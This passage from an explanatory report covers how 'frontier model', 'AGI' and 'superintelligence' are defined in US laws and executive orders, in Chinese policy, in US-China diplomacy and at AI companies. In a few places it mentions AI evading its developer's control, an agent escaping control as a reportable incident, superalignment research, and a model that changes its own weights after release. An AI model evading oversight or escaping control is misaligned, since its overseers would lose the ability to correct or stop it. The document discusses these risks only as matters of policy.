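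The term "general-purpose" has a clearer effect on which models the Act covers, because it makes generality the deciding feature. The rules therefore include ordinary chatbots well below the frontier, which a law about frontier models would probably have left out. They also exclude a model that can only design toxins, although the Bletchley summit had covered narrow systems of that kind.

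## "Frontier model" as a legal category in the United States

American lawmakers set their threshold for the most advanced AI models at 10^26 training operations, ten times the European figure. The number first appeared in a presidential order in October 2023, and California and New York later wrote it into law. The label for models above the threshold changed from "dual-use foundation model" to "covered model" to "frontier model". In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order that kept the word "frontier" but dropped the number. Under it, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide which models qualify.

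### Dual-use foundation models

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The order required companies to report to the government on their "dual-use foundation models". "Dual-use" usually describes technology with both civilian and military applications.

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, compares the order's two definitions. The broader one covered models that had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) and were very good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to be so. The examples were much the same as those in *Frontier AI Regulation* four months earlier: helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling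 powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. A model qualified even if its developer had added safeguards against those uses.

Before training a model, a company could not tell from this description whether it would have to report it. The order therefore required the Department of Commerce to write technical conditions, and supplied a numerical definition to use in the meantime. The reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. The threshold for biological models was a thousandth of the general one, which suggests that the drafters did not regard compute as a uniform measure of danger.

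Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### California's "covered models"

Meanwhile, California's legislature had used the same number in a bill known as SB 1047. Its term, "covered model", had no meaning beyond the bill's definition.

The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size, so that developers could not escape the law by training more efficiently. Critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the state Assembly replaced this performance test with a cost test. The bill then covered only models that both exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. *Legal Considerations* points out that the performance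 test would have brought in more models as training methods improved, while the cost test would have let models drop out as computing became cheaper.

The final text, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year, keep the ability to shut their models down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

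Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he questioned whether regulation should be based on cost and computation rather than a system's actual risks. He warned that a law limited to the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so.

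### The California report and its confused readers

Newsom then asked three academics to lead a working group on the subject. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) in June 2025. The report described frontier models as the most capable foundation models and listed eight examples, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, a fairly small Chinese model. It gave no numerical definition.

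The working group had published a draft in March and received more than 60 responses, mostly from universities, companies and civil society groups. According to the group's summary, the comments on definitions "primarily indicated confusion" about the use of closely related terms such as frontier AI, foundation models and artificial general intelligence, though other respondents liked having separate terms. The summary doesn't quote either group or give its size, so it is unclear how common the confusion was. The respondents were interested enough in AI policy to comment on a technical draft, so ordinary voters would probably have found the terms harder. None of the substantive changes listed in the final report concerns these terms.

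Bommasani and colleagues compared four kinds of threshold, based on the developer (such as its number of employees), the cost of training, the model's measured abilities, and the model's effect on the public (such as its number of users). They advised against using training compute alone, and suggested that it might work best as an easy first filter for models that deserve closer examination. They also warned against general measures of company size, because DeepSeek had shown that a small company could build a highly influential model, and because a size threshold might catch a huge firm in another industry that was only experimenting with AI.

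### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later training through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or begun training such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

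The law uses two measures that the working group had criticised, compute and company size, but size affects only how much a developer has to do. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report on each new frontier model, report serious safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they manage this risk, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of risks from models they use internally.

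"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
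- evade the control of its developer or user

In approving SB 53, Newsom accepted the same 10^26 threshold he had criticised a year earlier. The duties had changed far more than the definition. SB 53 does not require outside audits or a shutdown capability, and it does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, Anthropic, labour groups and AI safety groups supported the bill, two business groups opposed it, and three others wanted amendments. The lighter duties explain the bill's success better than the change of term from "covered" to "frontier".

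New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act had used the term "frontier model" from the start, but with a different definition. The original Senate text required a model to meet thresholds of both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. It also covered models made by "knowledge distillation", meaning they were trained on the outputs of a frontier model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended act on 27 March 2026.

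New York's new definition of a frontier model matches California's almost word for word, according to the comparison in Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Lawmakers removed the cost test, the clause on distillation, the annual audit and the ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, while California allows 15 days. Large developers must also file a statement of ownership and help pay for the office that supervises them. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

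| Text | Term | Which models qualify | Harm it is aimed at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | Dual-use foundation model | For reporting: over 10^26 operations, or over 10^23 on mainly biological data | Serious risks to security, the economy or public health |
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Covered model | Over 10^26 and over $100 million; some fine-tuned versions | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage |
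| SB 53 (2025) | Frontier model | Over 10^26 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| RAISE Act, original (2025) | Frontier model | Over 10^26 and over $100 million; distilled versions | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage |
| RAISE Act, amended (2026) | Frontier model | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Covered frontier model | Over a classified threshold for cyber capabilities | Cyberattacks |

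New York's change shows how a legal term can spread along with the duties attached to it. Legislators borrowed much of California's statute, including its framework requirement and its definition of catastrophic risk. Shared rules make compliance easier for companies, and would have done so whatever name California had chosen.

### The NSA's classified benchmark

On 2 June 2026, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed officials to develop a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting other officials.

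The designation does not depend on training compute or company revenue. The order also does not require a model to be general or among the best available, so a specialised hacking program could in principle qualify. Biological weapons and loss of control, which appeared in the Biden order and the state laws, are not among the criteria. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety to AI security. "Frontier" remained in use during that shift, so a government can use the term without committing to any particular list of dangers.

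Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing, but developers cannot opt out of having a model designated as covered. Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, complained that the NSA decides this through "a classified benchmark you can’t see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The order lets officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate".

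The Congressional Research Service pointed out the opposite problem, that dangerous models could escape review if major developers declined to take part or if officials defined the category too narrowly. It also noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. That requirement might reasonably lead developers to question how voluntary the arrangement was.

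The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), which calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Secrecy has a practical justification, since a published hacking test could help developers train models to score just below the threshold. But it also prevents anyone outside the government from checking whether similar models are treated the same.

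### Everyday harms and "AI systems"

Most state AI laws and proposals deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. ZwillGen (2025) adds that some states were considering rules for companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. These laws usually refer to "AI systems" or name a particular use. For example, Colorado enacted a duty of care for developers of AI systems and the organisations that use them, and Utah requires chatbots in various settings to identify themselves as artificial.

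Model size matters little under such laws. A small program that rejects older job applicants can break a discrimination law, although it falls far below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Even if an employer used a frontier model to screen applicants in the same way, the discrimination would not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because it would not kill or injure anyone or damage property.

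A companion chatbot is a harder case, because it could contribute to deaths. Suppose a frontier model gave harmful advice to 60 vulnerable users over a year, and all of them died. The total would exceed SB 53's threshold of 50, but the deaths would come from separate conversations rather than a single incident. Harmful advice of this kind is also not among the three types of conduct in the definition. The families would have to rely on laws about chatbots, consumer protection or negligence.

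The word "frontier" did not cause this division. California's SB 1047 already targeted mass casualties and cyberattacks when it used the term "covered model". The same legislature used a different term for a different problem when it passed a law on watermarks that applies to providers of "generative AI systems". A state with a law on catastrophic risk can also pass one on discrimination, and a company whose frontier model powers a hiring tool may have to obey both. But legislators can use "frontier" as a convenient name for a small group of companies that they can regulate without alarming every business that uses AI.

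### A model with 400 billion parameters

Suppose a start-up with $20 million in annual revenue trains a general-purpose model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model processes. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token: two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total is therefore about

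6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

That is just over a third of the American threshold. The start-up has no duties for this model under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. SB 1047 would not have covered it either, and the Biden order would not have required a report. But if the start-up had trained the model mainly on biological sequences, the total would have been 360 times the order's reporting threshold for such data.

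Now suppose a company with $10 billion in revenue trains an identical model. The answers are the same, because revenue matters under both state laws only after a model has passed the compute threshold. If the company also has a model above 10^26, it is a large frontier developer, but its duties under the state laws concern that larger model. In the European Union, either developer's model would pass the 10^25 threshold, and the law would presume that it posed systemic risk.

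The developer's size begins to matter if the same model is trained on 50 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

| Text | 3.6 × 10^25, either developer | 1.2 × 10^26, start-up | 1.2 × 10^26, large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | No report | Report | Report |
| SB 1047 | Not covered | Covered if training cost over $100 million | Covered if training cost over $100 million |
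| SB 53 | Not covered | Basic duties | Basic duties, plus a risk framework and risk assessments |
| RAISE Act, amended | Not covered | Basic duties | Basic duties, plus a risk framework, risk assessments and an ownership statement |
| Executive Order 14409 | Depends on the classified test | Depends on the classified test | Depends on the classified test |

A start-up with $20 million in revenue would need a lot of investors' money to train a model using 10^26 operations. *Legal Considerations* estimated, at the time of SB 1047, that a training run of that size would cost more than $100 million. Even if the start-up raised the money and trained the model, New York could do little to punish it for breaking its basic duties, because the penalty clause in the New York State Senate's amended text applies only to large frontier developers.

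The calculation also depends on what counts as training. Suppose the large company uses another 7 × 10^25 operations to have an older model write practice material for the 3.6 × 10^25 model. The total is 1.06 × 10^26, just over the threshold. SB 53 states that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count, but its definition does not mention generating training data. Casper, Bailey and Schreier found in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) that such questions remained unresolved because no standard method existed. They knew of only one public set of guidelines, published by the Frontier Model Forum, whose members would have to count their own compute.

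### A moving frontier and a fixed number

"Frontier" is a relative term, but SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations is fixed, so the models that pass it can differ from those considered frontier models. They already differed in 2025. QwQ-32B, one of the California report's examples of a frontier model, has about 32 billion parameters. By the estimate used above, it would need more than 500 trillion tokens of training to pass the threshold.

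Better training methods and distillation can both produce a highly capable model with less compute, as the Institute for Law & AI pointed out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), its comments on the California draft. Bommasani and colleagues added that developers were shifting compute from training to answering questions, which a training threshold does not count. The threshold can also become too low as chips get cheaper. Ordinary companies may then train models above 10^26 that are far behind the best, and would have duties that legislators intended for a handful of leading developers.

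The case for a compute threshold is mainly practical, because a developer can estimate how much compute it will use before training begins, and so knows in time whether it must prepare a safety report. *Legal Considerations* accepts this advantage but calls compute a proxy for capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for risk.

A test of capabilities removes one of those steps and would answer Newsom's objection about small but dangerous models. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, a memo from a Washington think tank, likewise argues that capturing the most worrying capabilities is more urgent than finding the technically correct definition. However, a developer learns the results only after training, too late to apply rules about how to train. Tests can also be unreliable, and people disagree about which to trust. SB 1047's early performance test would have relied on public benchmarks,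 which, unlike the NSA's, developers could at least have examined.

Another option is to regulate large AI developers rather than particular models or uses, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. A company would then remain covered even if its next model needed half as much compute. SB 53 partly takes this approach with its revenue test, but a company must first train a model using more than 10^26 operations. The proposal's weakness is that a small company can still build a powerful model, as DeepSeek showed.

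Legislators can also plan for the compute threshold to change. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset it from 2027. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The department must consider how early a developer can know whether the law applies, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The California report had recommended nearly the same criteria. New York's supervisory office will also recommend changes each year and has broad powers to write rules under the act.

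The word "frontier" may matter most in these reviews. SB 53 requires the department to keep the definition of "frontier model" focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If the best models grow, that requirement favours raising the threshold, which could exempt older models that are still dangerous. If the law had used the term "dangerous model", the department would have had more reason to keep the threshold where it was, or to lower it as training methods improved. The legislature recognised part of this problem in the opening findings of SB 53, which acknowledge that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that California may then need another law.

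## AGI in the rivalry between the United States and China

American companies and government advisers often describe AGI as the prize in a race with China. Whether China's leaders have the same goal depends partly on how one translates the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). *Rengong zhineng* is the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence, and *tongyong* means "general" or "general-purpose", so the phrase can mean either AGI or what the European Union calls general-purpose AI.

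### Translating the Politburo

In late April 2023 the Politburo, a group of 24 of China's most senior officials, mentioned general artificial intelligence in the published summary of a meeting on the economy. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* translates the key clause as "importance should be attached to the development of general artificial intelligence". In the same sentence, the Politburo called for an environment that encourages innovation and for attention to preventing risks.

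Others translated the phrase differently. The South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* used "AGI" and reported that no earlier Politburo statement had included it. *The Political Bureau of the Central Committee of the Communist Party* (2023), from the metals news service SMM, used "general artificial intelligence" on the day of the meeting. ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance* asked what would have to happen before China could declare AGI achieved, a question that makes sense only if the phrase names a milestone.

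The Politburo was endorsing machines as capable as people if the phrase meant AGI, or large models like the one behind ChatGPT if it meant general-purpose AI. Heide found a definition in Economic Daily, a state-run newspaper that explains the Party's economic policies. It describes an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". This is stricter than the definition in the EU's AI Act, under which a model can be general-purpose without being autonomous or creative. But a system could meet it without equaling a human at anything, so it is weaker than the usual definition of AGI.

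In the weeks after the meeting, Beijing's city government published a set of measures to promote the technology and a plan for partnerships with industry, both with the phrase in their titles. The city called the shortage of computing power "urgent" and planned to subsidise and pool capacity from Alibaba's cloud business and a local supercomputing centre. It also recruited nine initial partners to supply training data, and wanted regulators to assess any model that could sway public opinion on a large scale. Most of this would help companies train chatbots, which fits "general-purpose AI". But the city also wanted research on reasoning, agents, alternative routes to general AI and aligning AI with human intentions, which suggests a longer-term ambition.

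Heide concluded that Chinese policy had clearly shifted toward the kind of technology that OpenAI and DeepMind were pursuing. That could be true even if few Chinese officials had human-level AI in mind.

Other specialists disagree about how much further China has gone. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published in October 2025 by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, makes the strongest case that China is pursuing AGI. It describes AGI as an explicit goal of Chinese planning at every level, and cites local trials since 2020 and a list of AGI subfields drawn up in Shanghai. It also quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI.

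That quotation is weaker evidence than the local programmes. In DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, Helen Toner notes that the official summary of the April 2025 session mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. It does not mention general-purpose AI either. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the summary as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The headline calls for officials to be self-reliant and "strongly oriented toward applications". Xi clearly wanted China to lead in AI, but his message concerned practical use and independence from foreign suppliers.

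Some influential Chinese scientists want AGI in the strong sense. In March 2023 Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, proposed giving AGI the status of "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the Cold War programme behind China's nuclear weapons and first satellite. According to *AI proposals at two sessions AGI as two bombs one satellite*, he made the proposal as a member of a political conference that advises the government. The conference does not set policy, and Zhu's institute stood to benefit. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, interviewed in CSET's *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation*, believe that China is on a "quest" for AGI. They put the Chinese term for AGI first on their list of subjects that people misunderstand.

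The same dispute affects China's five-year plans, which set national priorities. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, began with the claim that a phrase in one of them meant AGI. A participant pointed out that provincial leaders' promotions usually depend on such priorities, so the plan would commit state resources in a way that China's 2017 AI strategy had not. The discussion also cited an article arguing that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" was the better translation. The plan's authority makes the phrase more important but doesn't settle its meaning. Local budgets would be better evidence than the wording, because a province that spends on chatbots and factory software is following the general-purpose reading, whatever the phrase was intended to mean.

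### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended that lawmakers fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the top recommendation of 32, according to the government technology site MeriTalk. The Commission proposed long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and asked the Pentagon to give the project the highest priority for industrial supplies.

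The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that equalled an ordinary professional in every field would meet the first criterion, but only something close to superintelligence would meet the second. Congress would not have known from this definition which level of capability it was funding, or when the programme had succeeded.

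The public case for the programme rested mostly on the general rivalry between the two countries. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the report's statement that the countries were "neck and neck", with the lead varying by technology. *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes*, a forum post about the report, says commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Helberg also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military. His argument gives a reason to want AGI first, but neither it nor the comparison of technologies shows that China was trying to build AGI.

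Several writers doubt that China is racing the United States to AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the story of a race for global dominance began as a fiction, promoted almost entirely in the West, and that the real race to AGI is between mostly American companies. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also denies that a race to AGI has started, though it accepts that some people believe one has. In October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) found that China was not obviously talking or behaving as if it wanted to beat the United States to superintelligence.

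The last of these judgements covers only what China does in public, and a secret programme might leave few traces. The Jamestown Foundation's evidence of local AGI projects also deserves weight, although it appeared almost a year after the Commission's report. Still, a government that proposes a crash programme because its rival has one should be able to point to the rival's programme. An American project on that scale could also have given China a reason to start its own, leading to the kind of arms race Gubrud feared when he first used the term AGI.

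### AGI in later federal texts

In the defence authorisation act for 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025, Congress told the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee must study technologies that could lead to AGI, assess how far China and other adversaries have got with them, and work out how the armed forces could adopt such systems while keeping control of them. Its report to Congress is due in January 2027.

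The reference to AGI probably widened the committee's study, which might otherwise have covered only the next few models the Pentagon planned to buy. Nobody gains or loses a right when the committee calls something AGI, so it can use a loose definition that would have caused trouble in a contract like Microsoft's. The act treats AGI as a possibility to prepare for and does not tell the Pentagon to build it.

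The Trump administration's main AI strategy, the AI Action Plan of July 2025, never mentions AGI. *Against racing to AGI* points out that the plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls victory "imperative". The plan presents the race as a contest for global dominance, in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Much of it therefore concerns data centres, energy, exports and wider use of AI. In November 2025, Trump used the comparison with the Manhattan Project to launch the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to apply AI to scientific research rather than to build AGI.

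AI companies relied on the term AGI more than the plan did. *Against racing to AGI* reports that Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both argued that democracies should develop AGI before authoritarian states. OpenAI also opposed certain rules, including some on the use of copyrighted material, arguing that they would hurt America's chances in the AGI race. Companies that want fewer restrictions have an interest in making that argument whether or not China is racing.

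### Two accounts of the same talks

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, the same month that Trump ordered the US government to call AI "Super Intelligence". Each government then published its own list of results. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of SI. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI. Both lists also promised a channel for communicating about incidents. The descriptions are so similar that the negotiators probably agreed on one text, and each side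 then used its own name for the technology.

The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's list does not include this agreement. Asked about the difference, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China respected the American choice of term and that countries could discuss the matter further "to seek consensus" (Xinhua, 2026, *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence*). In the Chinese transcript, the spokesperson uses only *rengong zhineng*, or "artificial intelligence" (Zhao, 2026, *美方用“超级智能”代替“人工智能”，外交部回应*). The spokesperson thus politely avoided both adopting the new name and contradicting Trump.

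The American government uses "SI" for all AI, so the two names cover the same systems. If "SI" meant superintelligence in the older sense, the channel would have had nothing to report in 2026. It matters more that neither government explained what would count as an incident. A Chinese model that helps criminals break into an American bank might qualify, or the channel might be only for an AI agent that has escaped its developer's control. Before the summit, according to Stan, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threatened national security. Each government would still have had to judge which incidents did.

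The two governments disagreed more clearly about international rules. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Two days after the lists came out, a Chinese spokesperson called for the United Nations to remain the "main channel" for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

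The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

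The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a more specific account, saying the presidents agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (quoted in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention military decisions.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
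|---|---|---|
| September: new dialogue | On the risks and benefits of "SI" | On the risks and benefits of "AI" |
| September: channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| September: name of the technology | Both sides agreed on "super intelligence" | China respects the American choice |
| September: international rules | Dialogue must not lead to global governance | The UN should be the main channel |
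| November: human control | Agreement that humans take part in military decisions | Xi's call for AI to remain under human control |

Bessent's own wording left more room for dispute than the choice between "SI" and "AI". He first referred to "any" military decisions, then to "major military actions" and finally to launching a "major military operation". Suppose an AI system picks a single truck as a target and a drone destroys it without anyone's approval. The first version would forbid this, but the other two might allow it. All three also leave open whether a human has to approve each decision or only be "involved" in it.

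### A race with or without AGI

The rivalry over AI began long before either government showed much interest in AGI. China's 2017 plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030 rarely mentioned general systems. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. American policymakers' view of the rivalry could also be described without the word AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes an account of private conversations with Joe Biden's senior officials, which found that every move was calculated to keep China from beating America "to the AI punch". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Republican member of the House who told a hearing, "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence". Senator Ted Cruz used the language of a race to argue against European-style regulation.

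China also spoke of AI in competitive terms. In 2023 a think tank under the state news agency Xinhua credited ChatGPT with speeding up China's efforts to catch up with the United States, according to The Star's *AI to drive China’s new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* (2023). American politicians were therefore right to see China as a rival, even if they misjudged its aims.

The idea of AGI could add a finishing line to the rivalry. A country that is slow to bring AI into its hospitals and factories can catch up later, so nobody wins that contest permanently. The Commission's proposal treated AGI as something a country acquires, like a bomb. If the first country to acquire it could use it to build still better AI, as Good had imagined, second place might be worth very little. That makes a pause for safety tests look dangerous, and an agreement with the rival look even more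 dangerous.

Replacing "AGI" with "advanced AI" would have substantially changed the Commission's recommendation, because a race to advanced AI has no defined end point. It would have changed little in the Action Plan, which already described a race without referring to AGI, or in the export controls, which apply to chips. Chips remained central in November 2026, when the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said after the meeting that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead, and that the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition".

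## How AI companies moved from AGI to superintelligence

American AI companies do not agree on a name for what they are building. OpenAI began writing about superintelligence in 2023, and by the end of 2025 Safe Superintelligence, Meta and Microsoft had each put the word in the name of a company or research team. Google DeepMind still uses "AGI", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers "powerful AI". All these names refer to systems more capable than those on sale when the companies chose them, whereas "SI", which some companies adopted after the US order of September 2026, means AI in general.

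### OpenAI's two words

On 22 May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*. They defined superintelligence as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They saw a possible existential risk and proposed an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would inspect and audit any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could restrict how developers used the resulting systems.

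They wanted much lighter regulation for everything below that level. They wrote that existing systems carried risks comparable to those of other internet technologies, and that strict rules for them would distract from superintelligence. The word "superintelligence" therefore separated the products OpenAI was selling from the systems it wanted governments to control. That distinction would have been harder to make in a statement about "AI", because the term includes ChatGPT.

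Six weeks later, in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Sutskever and Jan Leike announced a team to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intentions. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far, to be used over four years. Existing training methods relied on people to judge a model's answers and would stop working once the model understood more than its judges. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human and have many copies of it work on the problem. In a footnote, Sutskever and Leike explained that they had chosen "superintelligence rather than AGI to stress a much higher capability level", aiming for the harder target because they were unsure how fast AI would develop.

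The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had given the team a budget when it adopted the term "superintelligence", but did not protect that budget from the demands of its products.

Altman kept using the word "superintelligence", mostly in forecasts. In a September 2024 essay, he wrote that it might be "a few thousand days" away. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, pointed out that this could mean five and a half years or nearly fourteen. Siegler noted that the essay never mentioned AGI. TIME reported that in January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was turning its attention to superintelligence. Later that month, according to The Washington Times (2025), he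 complained that the hype was out of control and said OpenAI had not built AGI yet. The newspaper also found it notable that he made such predictions on his personal blog instead of the company's website.

OpenAI's April 2026 principles use both "AGI" and "superintelligence", but they associate superintelligence with a different danger from the one in 2023. Altman warned that a handful of companies might control it, and proposed giving as many people as possible access to AI. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* observes that he did not offer competition among many providers as an alternative. OpenAI could therefore pursue its solution by gaining more customers.

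### Safe, personal and humanist superintelligence

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They promised to work on a single goal and product, and to advance AI's capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Sutskever told Bloomberg that he meant "safe" as in nuclear safety, not as in "trust and safety", the industry's name for moderating content. So "safe" in the company's name concerns the danger of losing control of a machine.

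That promise is hard to test, because by late August 2026 SSI had neither released a model nor published any research, according to 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported speculation that SSI's first model would keep learning after release by changing its own weights. Some experts expected this to make the model safer, but others were not certain that SSI had built a safer AI. A model that keeps learning would be harder to check, since the version testers approved might differ from the one people use a month later.

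Mark Zuckerberg set out Meta's aim in *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated 30 July 2025. The letter never defines superintelligence. He wrote that it was "now in sight" because Meta's systems had slowly begun to improve themselves. He wanted everyone to have a superintelligence that knew them well, helped with their own goals and worked through devices such as glasses. Others in the industry, he said, wanted instead to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on "a dole of its output". Calling superintelligence "personal" thus frames the main risk as a question of who benefits from it. The letter's only reference to loss of control is a brief mention of "novel safety concerns".

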